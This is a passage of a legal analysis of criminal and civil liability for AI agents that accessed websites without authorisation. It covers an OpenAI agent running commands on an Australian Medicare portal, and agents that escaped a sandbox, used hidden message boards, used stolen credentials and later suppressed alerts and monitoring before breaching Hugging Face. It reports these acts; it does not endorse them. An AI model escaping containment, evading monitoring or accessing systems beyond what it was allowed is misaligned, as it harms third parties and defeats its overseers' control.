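That is plausible, since the portal exists to publish statistics. But the finding comes from OpenAI's own review, which had already been wrong about the credentials. Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI's agent got into a Medicare portal in June* (2026) points out that nobody has independently confirmed the finding.

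### Three accounts of how it got in

Albanese said the agent kept meeting blocks, "found a way around those blocks", gained unauthorised access to other areas and wrote files to the internal server (ABC News, *'Extreme concern': OpenAI agent hacked Australian public health website, prime minister says*, 2026). On his account, the incident resembles version C of the hospital-spending crawl, in which the site refuses the agent's requests and the agent finds another route.

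Two days later, the news site The Record published a very different explanation. For *Doubts grow over claims OpenAI agent hacked Australian Medicare portal*, Martin (2026) examined old copies of the website's code in the Internet Archive. The portal had needed no login for more than a decade. An upgrade in March 2025 added a login page and a guest route that signed in any visitor automatically. The site's own code directed people who wanted Medicare statistics to the guest route.

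On that evidence, the agent might have gone exactly where the site sent it. Martin also found innocent explanations for the other details. The site's public code may have contained the "internal" file names, and the files written to the server could have been chart images, which the site had created for every chart request since at least 2018. Ciaran Martin, a former head of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, told the reporter it was unclear whether this was a hack "in the normal sense of the term".

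The third account, OpenAI's email of 10 September, makes the innocent explanation much harder to accept. When someone opens an ordinary web page, the site's owner has decided what the server will send back. OpenAI wrote that its model had found a way to "make the server carry out instructions" submitted through the public reporting tool, which meant the model could choose what the server did. The model read parts of the site's program files and settings, obtained a list of files, and created a small test file and read it back. A statistics website has no reason to offer any of these functions to the public.

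Martin may still be right about how the agent reached the reporting tool. OpenAI wrote that the model had needed no private account or password, which fits a guest route that requires neither. But the guest route does not explain how the agent came to read the program behind the tool. The chart images do not fit well either, because most people would not use "test file" for a file that a site creates automatically for every visitor.

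OpenAI had little reason to exaggerate what its own model had done, and Services Australia's security staff confirmed on 15 September that the vulnerability existed, but not exactly how the agent used it. The agent's activity logs could show that, but neither OpenAI nor the government had released them when Martin wrote his article.

It is also unclear where the agent was blocked. It had just failed to get data from the Institute of Health and Welfare, so Albanese may have been referring partly to blocks on the institute's website. Those would be weak evidence that Services Australia had refused the agent access.

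OpenAI's September statement describes activity on four Australian websites. They range from something close to ordinary browsing to something close to a break-in.

| Body | What OpenAI said its models did | Nearest comparison |
|---|---|---|
| Services Australia | Ran commands; retrieved internal files, credentials and statistics; wrote files | A break-in, if OpenAI's description is accurate |
| NSW Bureau of Crime Statistics and Research | Sent requests through a public crime-mapping tool, which returned settings, logs and website metadata | An exposed record |
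| Victorian Department of Health | Found an exposed access key and used it to retrieve settings and survey statistics | A dropped key, unless the department meant the public to use it |
| Australian Institute of Health and Welfare | Retrieved statistics that appear to have been public; tried and failed to get past access controls | Ordinary browsing, plus failed attempts at a break-in |

The crime-mapping case shows how little effort an agent may need to collect internal material. The tool gave every visitor's browser the credentials for its requests, and the agent used them.

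### Would the Medicare access be an offence in Australia?

The obvious charge is under section 478.1 of the federal Criminal Code, which punishes intentional access to restricted data by someone who knows the access is unauthorised. OpenAI probably meets the causation requirement because it built the model, set the task and ran the software, and so contributed substantially to any access the agent gained.

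The published statistics were not restricted data, so a prosecutor would have to rely on the program files, settings and credentials. These are restricted data only if an access control system limited who could reach them. The defence could say that the portal signed in every visitor as a guest, so its controls kept nobody out. The prosecution would answer that a guest account is a form of access control, because it gives strangers a few permissions and withholds the rest.

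The prosecution seems to have the better argument if guests could reach the files only by exploiting a flaw. If an administrator had mistakenly given guests permission to run instructions and read those files, the defence would be much stronger, even though nobody wanted the public to have it. The server's settings in June should show which happened.

It should be easier to prove that the access was unauthorised, because OpenAI has publicly said that its models used the websites "in ways they were not authorised to". OpenAI also said that it had not authorised the model's actions, but under section 478.1 what matters is whether Services Australia allowed the access, not whether OpenAI did. That second comment is relevant mainly to the company's intention.

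OpenAI has a good defence on intention. It asked for a spending figure that the government publishes, and there is no public evidence that anyone at the company wanted the portal's program files. The case would be different if staff had told the model to use any available method, or had watched it break into other sites and then run it again with the same instructions.

The prosecution's biggest problem is proving knowledge. According to the published dates, OpenAI's security team learned what the agent had done weeks after the access, during the review that followed the July break-in. The offence requires knowledge at the time of the access in June, which neither the staff's discovery in August nor the company's slow and clumsy notice in September can establish.

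Earlier warnings could matter because the Medicare site was not the first target. Researchers at Transluce, a non-profit laboratory, found records of agents probing the Institute of Health and Welfare and two American websites in May and June. According to Martin, they linked the activity to groups of agents that others had already attributed to OpenAI, and said the agents were using real attack techniques while trying to complete mundane research tasks. OpenAI said much of this activity overlapped with cases it was already reviewing.

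If OpenAI's staff had noticed this probing by mid-June, they would have known there was a risk that an agent researching Australian statistics would attack a website. That would be strong evidence of recklessness, but section 478.1 requires knowledge. A prosecutor would need to show that the staff knew of the unauthorised access itself or had deliberately avoided finding out about it.

The prosecutor must also attribute that knowledge to the company. Under the Code's corporate rules, an employee, officer or agent of the company has to carry out the physical part of the offence. An "agent" here is someone with legal authority to act for the company, not a piece of software, so the prosecutor would point to the staff who ran the test. The prosecutor would then have to establish the company's knowledge through its board, a senior manager or its culture.

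Since no manager seems to have known about the access at the time, a prosecutor's most promising argument would be about OpenAI's culture. The prosecutor could argue that OpenAI tolerated break-ins by testing a model on the live internet without its usual safeguards and failing to notice what the model did for almost two months. OpenAI could reply that its staff were looking for harmful behaviour, and that nobody can read billions of runs as they happen. The case would be a difficult first test of the culture provisions, which are rarely used.

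### What the test file adds

Section 478.1 also covers the unauthorised modification of restricted data, and the Code defines modification to include adding to data. The test file could therefore support a separate charge. A chart image would not, because a visitor who asks a public tool for a chart has permission to make the site create one.

The same problem of knowledge would arise, because no one at OpenAI appears to have known about the file. A more serious federal offence, with a maximum sentence of ten years, covers unauthorised modification by a person who is at least reckless about impairing data. It also requires the person to know the modification is unauthorised, and a small test file is unlikely to have impaired anything.

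The file is more useful as evidence of what the agent was doing, since creating a file and reading it back is a common way to check whether one can write to a server. If a human tester had done this, a jury might well infer that they knew they had gone beyond a public reporting tool. But because an agent did it, the file doesn't show whether an employee was watching.

### No known police decision

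In September, The Record mentioned a possible referral to the Australian Federal Police. There is no public sign that police have decided whether to investigate or that prosecutors have charged anyone. As of 3 October, Bot Mutiny, an AI incident website, had found no report of an official finding that the access was unlawful. Information Age's *Experts say OpenAI should be charged for Medicare attack* (2026) shows that some people want a prosecution. On the facts public so far, however, a charge under section 478.1 would probably fail for lack of knowledge.

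The government has responded in other ways, setting up a taskforce and referring the incident to a parliamentary committee, where OpenAI's chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, appeared on 6 October. The company admitted that it had mishandled the incident, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI sorry for Australia hack, wants to rebuild trust* (2026). ABC News' *Australia to launch AI safety regulator after OpenAI's breach* (2026) reports that the government announced plans for the regulator in November.

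### The break-in at Hugging Face

The Hugging Face incident clearly went beyond browsing. According to Boone (2026), in *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*, OpenAI announced on 21 July that its AI had escaped from an isolated test environment, then used stolen credentials and a previously unknown vulnerability to get into Hugging Face's servers. Hugging Face said that the intrusion reached five customer datasets and seemed to be an attempt to find the answers to a cybersecurity test.

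The fullest timeline comes from a lawsuit by Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology (LASST), a non-profit. It is one side's account, but much of it relies on two reports published on 26 August, one by OpenAI and one by METR, an independent research organisation. Bot Mutiny's *Nonprofit Sues OpenAI Over Agents' Hugging Face Breach* (2026) summarises the complaint.

OpenAI was testing how well an internal model could hack. It had turned off the filters that stop its public models from helping with dangerous cyber activity, and it relied on the test environment to keep the agents off the internet. According to LASST, the agents turned an internal software tool into a hidden message board. By 26 May they had used a flaw in that tool to reach the internet, and on 26 June they took full control of the tool.

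OpenAI took the compromised tool offline on 5 July and resumed testing on 7 July. The agents quickly built another message board. LASST says that on 10 and 11 July the agents used leaked credentials and a malicious dataset to get into Hugging Face's systems, and gained administrator access to several groups of its servers within 13 hours. About 700 agents took part.

The access was almost certainly unauthorised. Hugging Face protected these systems, and an intruder who uses stolen credentials is unauthorised even on the narrow American view that only a technical barrier counts. The agents also overcame a security measure protecting the data, as German law requires for an offence. What the people at OpenAI intended or knew is harder to determine.

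The agents' written reasoning shows what a person knew only if someone read it in time, as with the log in version B of the hospital-spending crawl. LASST quotes METR's finding that some agents described their conduct as "out of scope and unethical", and an OpenAI post in which another agent called the plan "clearly infrastructure hacking". Those words would be close to a confession if employees had written them, but agents wrote them, and METR also found that the agents made no attempt to notify humans.

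The two days between 5 and 7 July may be more important, because people made the decisions during that time. If staff took the tool offline because they had discovered agents using it to reach the internet, they knew before the attack that the test environment had failed, and restarting the test without a reliable fix would look reckless. If they had noticed only a fault in the tool and repaired it, the restart would be much weaker evidence of recklessness.

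Even the first possibility does not show that OpenAI intended its agents to enter Hugging Face's servers. An engineer who knows that an agent has escaped once may realise that it could attack somebody, but not want it to or know whom it will attack. The CFAA's main access offence requires intention, so that engineer's recklessness would not be enough.

### LASST's lawsuit

LASST sued OpenAI in San Francisco on 29 September. Its main allegation is that OpenAI broke section 502, California's computer-crime law, by knowingly accessing Hugging Face's computers without permission or causing something else to access them. It also alleges that OpenAI took or used data without permission and introduced a "computer contaminant", a term that covers malicious code.

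Section 502 lets the owner of an affected computer sue, but Hugging Face is not a party to the case. LASST therefore relies on California's Unfair Competition Law, which prohibits unlawful, unfair or fraudulent business practices and allows others to sue if they have suffered a loss of their own. LASST says its staff diverted dozens of hours from other projects to brief regulators and the public about the incident. California's Supreme Court accepted a similar argument from a doctors' association in 2023, but OpenAI may dispute whether these hours count as a loss.

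According to *OpenAI hit with landmark lawsuit following Hugging Face hack* (Lotz, 2026), LASST alleges both that the agents "knowingly" accessed Hugging Face and that people working for OpenAI caused this while knowing about it or being wilfully blind to it.

The allegation about the agents is the weaker of the two. If a California court treated the agents as tools, as the Ninth Circuit did in the Perplexity case, they would have no knowledge to attribute to OpenAI. LASST also relies on section 1714.46 of the Civil Code, which stops OpenAI from blaming the agents' autonomy, but that section would not supply the missing knowledge.

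The allegation about employees fits the statute better, but it needs evidence. LASST points out that OpenAI disabled safeguards and gave the agents tasks they could not solve as intended. These decisions show that OpenAI took a risk. Wilful blindness requires more, for example that an engineer suspected the agents had reached the internet and chose not to check. If the case goes ahead, internal messages from late May to early July could show whether anyone did that.

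LASST has a fallback argument, because a business practice can be unfair without breaking another law. LASST argues that OpenAI makes other organisations bear the consequences of its unsafe decisions. A court could accept that argument without finding that anyone at OpenAI knew about the break-in as it happened.

Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI lawsuit asks court to stop its AI agents hacking again*, reports that LASST seeks court orders rather than damages. One order would forbid OpenAI from "knowingly" accessing computers without authorisation, including through its AI agents. That order might achieve little. If agents broke into another company and no OpenAI employee noticed, OpenAI could argue that it had not knowingly accessed anything, and the parties would have the same dispute again.

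OpenAI called Hugging Face "a serious incident" but said the lawsuit was "completely without merit".

### California's lawsuit

California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI in the same court on 16 November. This is also a civil case, so it cannot lead to a criminal conviction. Bonta relies on the Unfair Competition Law and public nuisance, which concerns interference with rights a community shares. AFP's *California Sues OpenAI Over Hugging Face Hack* (2026) quotes the allegation that OpenAI knowingly developed and tested its technology "without the safeguards and monitoring necessary to adequately protect the public".

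The word "knowingly" has a different role here. LASST has to connect OpenAI's staff to unauthorised access to one company's computers, whereas Bonta alleges that they knew about a general danger. *California sues OpenAI for Hugging Face and other incidents* (Smalley, 2026) reports his claim that OpenAI tested models that it "knew to be dangerous" in a flawed environment, deliberately left out protections, and ignored obvious signs in the preceding weeks that agents had escaped.

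In criminal law terms, that is mostly an allegation of recklessness. Even if Bonta proved all of it, it would probably not establish the intention that the CFAA requires. But it may be enough for his claims, which do not require proof that anyone at OpenAI knew the agents were inside Hugging Face.

| | LASST | California |
|---|---|---|
| Legal basis | Unfair Competition Law, mainly through section 502 | Unfair Competition Law and public nuisance |
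| What OpenAI allegedly knew | That its agents were accessing Hugging Face without permission, unless staff chose not to find out | That its models were dangerous and its testing environment was flawed |
| What the plaintiff wants | Court orders and legal fees | Court orders, penalties of $2,500 per violation, restitution and surrender of profits |

Bonta also accuses OpenAI of deceiving the public. Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026) reports his claim that OpenAI told investigators about more than 80 incidents in which it lost control of agents during testing, but publicly disclosed only 27. That difference could support the deception claim regardless of when OpenAI discovered the incidents. For recklessness, an incident would be evidence of what OpenAI's staff knew before the July attack only if they had noticed it by then, rather than in a later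 review.

OpenAI spokesperson Drew Pusateri replied that the lawsuit seemed to single out the company over a problem every major AI laboratory had identified. He said OpenAI had published detailed technical and independent reports, strengthened its safeguards and cooperated with the attorney general. Bonta says the company obstructed his investigation by refusing to provide details of all the incidents it knew about.

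If other laboratories have had similar trouble, that may help OpenAI argue that its precautions were normal for the industry, although a whole industry can take an unreasonable risk. It does not help OpenAI deny that it knew of the risk, because if every major laboratory has identified the problem, OpenAI must have identified it too.

So far these are allegations. OpenAI admits that its agents broke into Hugging Face and that it should have handled the Australian incident better, but no court has ruled on what its staff knew or whether the company broke any law.

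Boone reports that Bonta's complaint also cites OpenAI's October disclosure that agents working inside the company had been able to suppress alerts and turn off monitoring. This could help explain why staff missed some earlier incidents, but it would be a much weaker excuse for a later one, because OpenAI now knows that its agents may be breaking into other people's computers even when it receives no alerts.

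## Should recklessness be enough, and for whom?

Australia's access offence requires knowledge, and nobody at OpenAI seems to have known in June that its agent was inside the Medicare statistics site. Politicians in Australia and the United States now want offences that would be easier to prove against companies whose AI agents break into computers. They had hacking in mind, so some of their proposals would change little for a scraper that comes upon an exposed record.

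### The Hawley and Murphy bill

US senators Josh Hawley, a Republican, and Chris Murphy, a Democrat, announced the AI Agent Accountability Act on 1 October 2026, in a news release that Targeted News Service carried. Graham (2026) reports in *AI firms should be held liable for their models’ actions, lawmakers say* that they have introduced the bill. It will lapse unless Congress passes it before the current term ends in early January 2027.

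The bill would amend the CFAA. A Taiwanese news report, 葉 (2026), *美國參議員推AI Agent責任法案 防範惡意自動化攻擊*, summarises its main provisions. An operator would be criminally and civilly liable for running an agent while knowing that it would recklessly cause damage or loss by hacking. A developer would be liable for lacking reasonable safeguards against hacking if it knew or should have known that its agent could hack. The US Attorney General and state attorneys general could bring cases.

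The effect of the operator rule depends largely on whose recklessness it means. Software cannot be reckless in the legal sense, but if "recklessly" describes the agent, the operator must still know what the agent will do, and the bill hardly lowers the standard. Roll Call's *Senators debate liability for ‘rogue’ AI agents* (2026), however, describes Hawley's plan as making users liable for reckless deployment. That would be a big change, because the CFAA's existing offence of recklessly causing damage still requires intentional access. Under that rule, an engineer who restarts a test after an agent has escaped might be guilty even without wanting it to attack anybody.

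The developer rule goes further. Hawley told a Senate hearing that he was concerned about firms that make a product "in a reckless kind of way", but "should have known" is a negligence standard, so a court could convict a developer that had never noticed the risk. The developer of a leading model would by now find it hard to claim that it had no reason to know the model could hack, so most cases would depend on whether the safeguards were reasonable.

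If state attorneys general could bring criminal cases under the CFAA, they would not be bound by the Justice Department's charging policy, which requires knowledge.

Executive Order 14409, the June 2026 order on intrusions that use AI, changes much less. It may lead to more prosecutions, but only Congress can change the elements of the offence. In *Trump’s AI liability push leaves rogue-agent blame unclear*, Stanciuc (2026) reports that the White House wants lawsuits rather than new rules to keep AI safe, and that experts doubt American law covers rogue agents. In *Trump’s AI Liability Push Opens Blame Game for Models Gone Rogue*, Eastland (2026) expects this approach to lead to conflicts over who pays.

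### Australia's "failure to prevent" offence

On 10 November 2026 the Australian government published 18 recommendations from a rapid review of the Medicare incident and accepted all of them. It did not publish the review's findings. The eighth recommendation, set out in Bot Mutiny's *Australia AI Incident Reporting After OpenAI Medicare Breach* (2026), is that the Attorney-General's Department consider options for reforming the criminal law.

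One option is criminal penalties for "egregious regulatory non-compliance", but Parliament has not yet passed the rules that a company would have to break. The duties under consideration include managing serious risks and rapidly reporting incidents to the government. An AI developer that found patients' letters and failed to report it for a month might therefore one day commit an offence.

The other option is a new offence. Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) quotes wording that would cover a company "responsible for developing an AI model that engages in harmful conduct" if the company "fails to take reasonable steps to prevent that harm". The government plans to introduce AI legislation in 2027 but has not said what form any criminal offence would take. Bot Mutiny cites a Guardian report that OpenAI will not face criminal penalties over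 the Medicare incident. When a reporter asked whether the incident would have breached the proposed laws, Albanese did not directly answer.

The best-known model for such an offence is section 7 of the UK's Bribery Act 2010. A company is guilty if a person associated with it, such as an employee or a sales agent, bribes someone to win business for it. The prosecution does not have to show that any director knew about the bribe. The company has a defence if it proves, on the balance of probabilities, that it had "adequate procedures" to prevent bribery. Government guidance says these should be proportionate to the company's risks, and describes risk assessments, staff training, checks on business partners and regular reviews.

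In 2018 a jury rejected the defence and convicted Skansen Interiors, a refurbishment contractor with about 30 staff. The company had discovered that its managing director was paying bribes for office contracts, and had reported this to the police itself. It argued that such a small company did not need elaborate controls, and that its policies already told staff to be honest.

A scraping company's equivalent of adequate procedures might be a list of approved sites, a filter for private data, alerts that reach a named person and a tested way of stopping a crawl. A general instruction to respect privacy would probably help the company no more than Skansen's honesty policy helped Skansen.

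But legislators cannot copy section 7 unchanged for AI agents. It applies only if the associated person's conduct amounts to a bribery offence, and an AI agent cannot commit an offence. The Australian review avoids this problem by referring to a model's "harmful conduct", a much vaguer idea than bribery. Under that wording, if an agent reads 40 patients' letters and nobody finds out, a court would have to decide whether the loss of privacy is itself a harm.

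The burden of proof may also differ. Under the Bribery Act, the company must prove that its procedures were adequate. The review's wording seems to make the lack of reasonable steps part of the offence, so the prosecution would have to prove it.

A larger gap is that the Australian offence would apply only to companies that develop models. If the company in the hospital-spending crawl had rented its model from another firm that built it, that firm might be guilty of failing to prevent harm, but the offence would not cover the company that chose the hospital websites and never read the log.

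### Reform in the United Kingdom

British ministers have been reviewing the Computer Misuse Act since 2021, but lowering its standard of fault has not been their main concern. In December 2025 the security minister, Dan Jarvis, said the government was considering a statutory defence for researchers who find and report security flaws, provided they kept to certain safeguards. Such a defence might have helped Daniel Cuthbert, a security tester whom a London judge convicted after he tested a charity appeal's website. It would not help a company compiling spending figures, which is not looking for security flaws.

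The Home Office came closer to addressing the problem of kept letters in a 2023 consultation. It asked whether the law should allow action against people who possess or use data that somebody else obtained through a computer-misuse offence. Even a law like that would not cover version D of the crawl. Nobody had the knowledge that the access offence requires when the agent opened the letters, so they were not obtained through an offence.

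### What the proposals would do about the hospital letters

The operator rule in the Hawley and Murphy bill depends on damage or loss, and only reading a letter damages nothing. Under the CFAA, "loss" includes the reasonable cost of responding to an offence, so a hospital's payments to experts who traced the agent's requests might count. But the Supreme Court said in *Van Buren* that the definition focuses on technological harms, such as corrupted files. The cost of writing to 40 patients does not fit that definition well.

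The table also includes the simpler reform of accepting recklessness about permission, as New Zealand does. Unless otherwise noted, its entries apply where nobody at the company saw the warning in version B or the refusal in version C at the time.

| Proposal | Is damage or harm needed? | A: nobody notices | B: log says letters look private | C: agent gets round a refusal | D: letters kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
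| Hawley and Murphy bill, operators | Damage or loss | No offence | No offence unless the hospital had a loss | Possible if there was a loss and staff expected such behaviour | No offence |
| Hawley and Murphy bill, developers | Hacking; damage may not be needed | Unlikely | Unlikely | Possible if safeguards were poor | No offence |
| Australian failure to prevent | Harm, not yet defined | Possible if lost privacy is a harm | Possible, especially if nothing made the agent stop | Likely if lost privacy is a harm and safeguards were poor | Unclear, because people kept the letters, not the model |
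| Recklessness about permission | No | Only if staff saw the risk at launch | As A, but likely if someone read the log and carried on | Likely if staff knew the agent tended to do this | No offence |

Lowering the fault standard also does not make access unauthorised. If Congress or the Australian parliament made recklessness enough and changed nothing else, versions A and B would probably still be lawful in the Ninth Circuit and in Australia, because no access control protected the letters.

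### When only the software noticed

Supporters of a lower standard argue that knowledge is too hard to prove when software rather than a person detects the relevant facts. Tony Burke, Australia's home affairs minister, said there should never be "an argument that someone didn't know the computer was loaded". Paul Ohm, a law professor at Georgetown University, told the American hearing that the published accounts of the July break-in would read like an indictment if "AI agent" were replaced with "OpenAI employee" (Johnson 2026, *The legal questions raised by agentic AI hacks*). Leonard Bailey, a former head of the Justice Department's cybersecurity unit, told Johnson that he would not turn to a CFAA charge for these hacks under current law.

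But an unread log, as in version B, proves neither recklessness nor knowledge. The lower standard makes most difference when the agent is launched. A prosecutor would only have to show that staff realised the agent might open records without permission and unreasonably went ahead, not that they knew it would. That would be fairly easy to prove against a company whose earlier crawls had collected patients' letters.

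Elimu Kajunju, a lawyer at Rimon Law, thinks the present standard may already be low enough. He told Johnson that only the first company to suffer such an incident could say it did not know what its agents might do. This seems to prove less than he suggests, because knowing that an agent can break into computers is different from knowing that it will break into one during its next task. Knowing that it can is a good description of recklessness, though, so his point is better as an argument for changing the law than as an interpretation of the current law.

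Making recklessness enough for liability would also leave companies with some reason not to read their agents' warnings. A failure-to-prevent offence handles this better, because a company that never monitored its agents would struggle to argue that it had taken reasonable steps.

### Who can control the risk

Hawley compares AI agents to other products and thinks their makers should answer for the harm the agents do. LawAI, a research group, similarly wants to place responsibility on those best able to protect people. It recommends strict liability for AI developers and some deployers, but for much graver harms than stumbling on private data, such as attacks on critical infrastructure and injuries from biological or nuclear weapons.

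The argument from control has some force for exposed records, since the operator can take precautions and the patient cannot.

The hospital could have prevented everything by setting a password, as an operator would point out. But that only shows that both organisations were careless with the same letter, and it doesn't explain why the company ignored a warning.

A better objection is that many operators have very little control. Someone who rents an agent and types in a goal may be unable to change how it reacts to a refusal. If control is the reason for liability, the law should expect more of a scraping firm that configures its own agents than of its customers, and the Australian proposal is right to address developers, even though it addresses only them.

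### Journalists, researchers and search engines

If recklessness is enough, the offence could cover people whose work the public needs. Security researchers and reporters often suspect that they lack permission, because finding records that should not be open is part of their job. The researchers who audited the CommonPool dataset, for example, went looking for private documents. A search engine's staff know that a few of the billions of pages they index will expose somebody's data. All of these people can answer a charge that requires knowledge by saying that they did not know any particular page was off limits, but if recklessness is enough, they may have to show that they had a good reason for taking the risk.

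Defenders of a recklessness standard usually argue that taking a risk for a good reason is not reckless. New Zealand has such a standard, and nobody was charged over the budget searches. Section 170 of the UK's Data Protection Act covers recklessness but includes a public-interest defence for journalists.

The requirement that a risk be unjustified is only partly reassuring, because a court decides whether it was justified long after the police have searched somebody's home. In Missouri, Renaud waited about four months to learn that he would not face charges. A broader offence would give an embarrassed official more grounds for seeking a prosecution. An express defence for journalism and security research would help more than a general test of reasonableness, because an editor could find out beforehand what a reporter is allowed to do.

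Search engines are harder to protect with a defence of that kind, since most of their crawling is neither journalism nor research. They would have to rely on the usefulness of the whole index and on their precautions, such as removing private pages quickly. That should be enough for a careful company, but its managers may not want to depend on a jury's view of how careful they were.

### Would hospitals stop locking their files?

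Another objection is that site owners will take less care if the criminal law protects files they have left open. A wider offence would also make it easier for them to blame whoever found the files, as officials did in Nova Scotia, New Zealand and Missouri.

The effect on security is probably small. An EU regulator can fine a hospital for failing to protect patients' data, no matter who finds it, and American hospitals have security duties under federal health-privacy rules. Administrators also can't sensibly rely on the criminal law to keep out thieves in other countries.

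A legislature could reduce the problem further by accepting recklessness only where the site had given some sign that access was refused. The offence would then cover version C if staff had seen a real chance that the agent would ignore the hospital's refusals, but it would not cover versions A and B. Owners would still have a reason to put up at least a basic barrier, but the offence would not protect patients whose hospital had put up none.

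### Lawsuits and fines instead

Lowering the criminal standard may be unnecessary if other law can hold AI companies accountable. Ohm told senators that state tort law and the Federal Trade Commission's power over unfair and deceptive practices could do so. He also saw a place for criminal law, but warned that the need to prove intent could limit it, and urged Congress to adopt strict liability for AI developers. In Axios' *Making companies liable could rein in runaway AI* (2026), Ryan Clarkson, whose law firm sues AI companies, argues that existing consumer-protection and product-liability law can provide much of that accountability.

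Some members of Congress want to make such lawsuits easier. Representative Lori Trahan's CLAIM Act would help third parties sue AI developers, as Semafor's Nicholas Wu (2026) reports in *Democrat rolls out AI liability proposal*. According to a summary on the Senate Judiciary Committee's website, the AI LEAD Act would let attorneys general and private parties sue developers over defective designs or failures to warn.

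These remedies would be more useful to a company whose server had crashed than to a patient, who may never find out about the copying and would struggle to put a price on the harm. A regulator is better placed, since it can investigate without waiting for a complaint.

Toby Walsh, an Australian AI researcher, doubts that fines can work, because he says AI companies are so wealthy that "it's almost impossible to fine them enough". A court cannot imprison a company, so convicting one normally leads to a fine. Walsh's argument therefore supports prosecuting the people in charge, and Murphy has also said that executives could face prison. A failure-to-prevent offence modelled on the Bribery Act would not make executives liable, because only the company can be guilty of it.

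Criminal liability may also discourage companies from reporting incidents. The Australian review recommends considering compulsory reporting of AI safety incidents within a fixed time. It also suggests protecting companies that disclose incidents and near misses, with protections similar to an existing rule that limits how the government may use what an organisation tells it about a cyber attack. In the United States, the AI Kill Switch Act would require companies to report certain incidents to the Department of Homeland Security and preserve forensic records, according to Rep. Lieu's office.

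An engineer who reports that an agent has opened patients' letters helps the hospital close the leak, but the report also shows that the company was aware of the risk before its next crawl. If recklessness is enough for a conviction, a cautious lawyer may advise the engineer to write down as little as possible. Courts could counter this by treating a prompt report as good evidence that the company acted reasonably, and a law could require them to.

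### Different standards for companies and people

The case for making recklessness enough seems strongest for businesses that run scrapers or AI agents on a large scale, because they decide in advance to take the risk and can usually reduce it cheaply. The case is much weaker for a person using a browser, who decides in a few seconds whether to click and may have only a page's title to go on.

A legislature could therefore keep knowledge as the standard for individuals and accept recklessness for businesses that run automated software, with a defence for journalism and security research. But a student's hobby crawler can access as much private data as a small company's, and it would be strange to treat the student more leniently only because nobody paid for the crawl. A rule based on the number of automated requests would avoid that result, but operators would have an incentive to stay just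 below any threshold.

Neither version would cover staff who find the letters later and keep them, because both concern access. Countries without an offence like section 170 would need one to cover those staff. Its fault requirement would also be less contentious, since a person who has read a patient's letter and decides to keep it has had time to think.
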